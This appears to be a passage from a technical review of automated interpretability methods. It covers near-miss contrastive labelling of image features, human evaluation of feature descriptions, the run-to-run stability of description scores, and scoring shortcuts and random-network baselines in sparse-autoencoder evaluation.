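In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) added near misses to the examples used to describe image features. For each strongly activating image, they found the most similar image that activated the feature less than average. They then asked a vision-language model what was present in the first group but absent from the second. For 200 features, the number of different labels among 600 suggestions rose from 390 to 529. The labels also predicted activations better for all but one of the models tested,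 by more than 18% in the best case.

They also used near misses to choose among existing labels. If p and n are the vectors of an activating image and its near miss, both of length 1, the method computes

v = p − γ(p · n)n

With γ = 1, this removes the part of p that lies along n. The method then averages the results over all pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the label whose vector best fits the average. It extends SemanticLens, a method by Dreyer and colleagues. For one feature, SemanticLens chose a spider label because most of the images that activated it most strongly showed spiders. The extended method also used near misses, which contained insects and spiders but no webs, and correctly chose "spider web".

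To test the labels, the researchers generated images from them and measured how strongly the images activated the feature. For ResNet-50 units, the average rose from 28% of the maximum activation with SemanticLens to 34% with near misses. But the correlation between labels and activations on ordinary images, averaged over four sets of features, rose only from 0.233 to 0.242. A method that fits labels to the whole activation range reached 0.276 without near misses. Near misses therefore mainly helped identify what activates a feature strongly.

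Near misses can also remove too much. The near misses for an elephant feature showed other animals, so the method discarded what all animals share and chose the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. In a network for skin images, the near misses were so similar to the activating images that the correlation fell from 0.183 to 0.122. Setting γ to 0.5 corrected the elephant label and reversed part of the drop in correlation on skin images.

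Researchers can also write new inputs instead of searching a dataset. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe a system that proposes competing descriptions and writes prompts to test them. The resulting descriptions were better than those written in a single attempt. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that an earlier method had described as responding to third-person singular verbs. Texts written to match that description did not activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

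### How people judge and use descriptions

Paulo and colleagues also compared their automatic scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. Raters judged how well the description fitted each passage they saw, on a scale from 1 to 4. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 descriptions, each correlation is uncertain by more than 0.1, so the true order of the three methods could be different.

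A rater who sees "don't stop" will approve the description "the word stop" because it fits that passage, even if the feature responds only to the full phrase. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) argues that most human evaluations measure only recall, the share of activating inputs that a description covers, and don't test whether it also covers inputs that leave the feature inactive. So a correlation of 0.69 shows that fuzzing agrees with people's judgments of fit, but not that either detects descriptions that are too broad.

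An alternative is to have people judge whether a description applies to inputs from the whole activation range, then correlate their answers with the activations. This tests how well people can predict activations from the description alone. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) describes a design with 180 inputs per neuron and three raters per input, at about $2.20 per description. The expected error of the correlation is around 20% to 25%, so the method is better suited to comparing ways of writing descriptions than to confirming that a single description is accurate.

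Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, asked 24 AI experts to write their own inputs. Participants saw only a description of a GPT-2 feature, then wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss. The score for each participant was

highest activation of the three phrases − activation of the near miss

The study compared feature descriptions written in ordinary sentences with descriptions in a structured language that specifies, for instance, an exact word or a category of words. Participants did as well or better with the structured descriptions for 9 of 12 features. Extra detail in the ordinary sentences sometimes misled them. One feature responded to variants of "expected to", but its description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. A participant therefore offered, as a near miss, a sentence that only mentioned the phrase, but it activated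 the feature strongly.

Descriptions could also be too brief. The structured description of another feature said only "days of the week", and many participants wrote single words such as "Monday". These activated the feature only slightly, because it responds to days within full sentences. Examples would have shown this, so a description with a few examples may work better than either alone. The experiment could not test this because it compared only two kinds of description. The researchers also chose features that had accurate descriptions of both kinds, so the results measure how well people use accurate descriptions but not how common such descriptions are.

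In the study by Chiaburu and colleagues, by contrast, people saw the examples and wrote the descriptions themselves before predicting activations. To separate the value of the descriptions from the value of the examples, an experiment would have to give one group the descriptions, another the examples and a third both, all for the same features.

### The luck of the draw

Two random samples of a feature's examples can lead to different descriptions. Boggust and colleagues found that their structured method produced identical descriptions from different samples 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for two methods that produce ordinary sentences. Descriptions with different wording can still lead to the same prediction.

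van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined how stable the scores are. For dictionary features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, they changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score from run to run, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score in one run is almost no help in predicting its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0.

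| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Scores hardly changed when the researchers reworded a description, but drawing new passages changed the ranking of features almost completely. The ten features with the best simulation or detection scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another little more than they would by chance. The descriptions stayed similar across draws, so most of the instability probably comes from the passages used for scoring, although a similarity measure could miss a small but important change, such as the loss of "after don't" from a description.

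A claim that one particular description is good therefore needs scores from several draws. Van der Ben and colleagues also question comparisons between types of dictionary, because the choices in the procedure caused more variance than the type did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of dictionary for less than 7%. But these percentages describe scores of single features. Averaging over 250 features shrinks independent errors from the draw by a factor of √250, or about 16. It does not remove the effects of other choices, such as the text collection. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four text collections, so a fair comparison has to use the same texts.

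### High scores without the description

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a flaw in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature descriptions. In the tests for GPT-2, inactive passages had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, while active passages had 1.9. Within each test, every inactive passage had the same number of marked tokens.

Chen's simplest rule classifies a passage as inactive if it has exactly a certain number of marks. Given that number, the rule was right 96.9% of the time without using the description or the text, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had scored the descriptions. Another rule, which infers the number from the marks, was right 90.2% of the time on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

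OpenAI's simulation data have a related weakness, because they mix strongly activating texts with random ones. Across 400 neurons, GPT-4's simulator scored an average of 0.160. A prediction that gave every token its text's true average activation would have scored 0.288. A prediction can therefore score higher than GPT-4's by using only the neuron's average activation on each text, without identifying which words activate it.

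The flaw does not prove that language models used the marks to their advantage. When Chen gave active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks, one model's score changed by only 0.1 percentage points. In a separate test on newly cut passages, the predictions of a commercial model called Jev had a correlation of 0.331 when it was given the correct descriptions and 0.013 when it was given descriptions from other features, so its predictions depended on the description. Chen found no proof that published rankings of features are wrong.

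A fuzzing score of 84% alone is therefore not evidence of a good description. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence only if it is higher than the score of every rule that ignores the description, and if shuffling the descriptions removes that advantage.

### Hidden meanings and untrained networks

Even a test without such shortcuts can miss part of what a feature does. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on 0.01% of tokens. In a random sample of 1,000 tokens, the probability that neither appears is

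0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

so such a test will usually contain nothing that could confirm or refute the description.

Testing on more active passages helps, but a description that omits one of two equally common meanings can still get a typical score. Suppose the description mentions only Socrates, and half of the active test passages are about Los Angeles. The model will recognise 50% of the active passages and may reject all the inactive ones, for a detection score of 75%. That is slightly above the median of 74% in the study by Paulo and colleagues.

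A dictionary can have a good average score even when the features that matter most for explaining the model's behaviour are poorly described. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features that contribute most to the total activation tend to be less interpretable and more redundant. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently active features supply 7.8% of the activation on an input. In an ordinary average over a dictionary of 16,000 features, those ten would have a combined weight of only 0.06%.

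Chen also cites *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Heap and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on language models with random weights score close to dictionaries trained on ordinary models. One possible reason is that even a random network passes on information about which words are in the text, so a dictionary can find features for particular words. The descriptions of these features may be correct. But as with the units of the untrained ResNet-50, a good score is evidence that the network learned the feature only if an untrained copy scores clearly lower.
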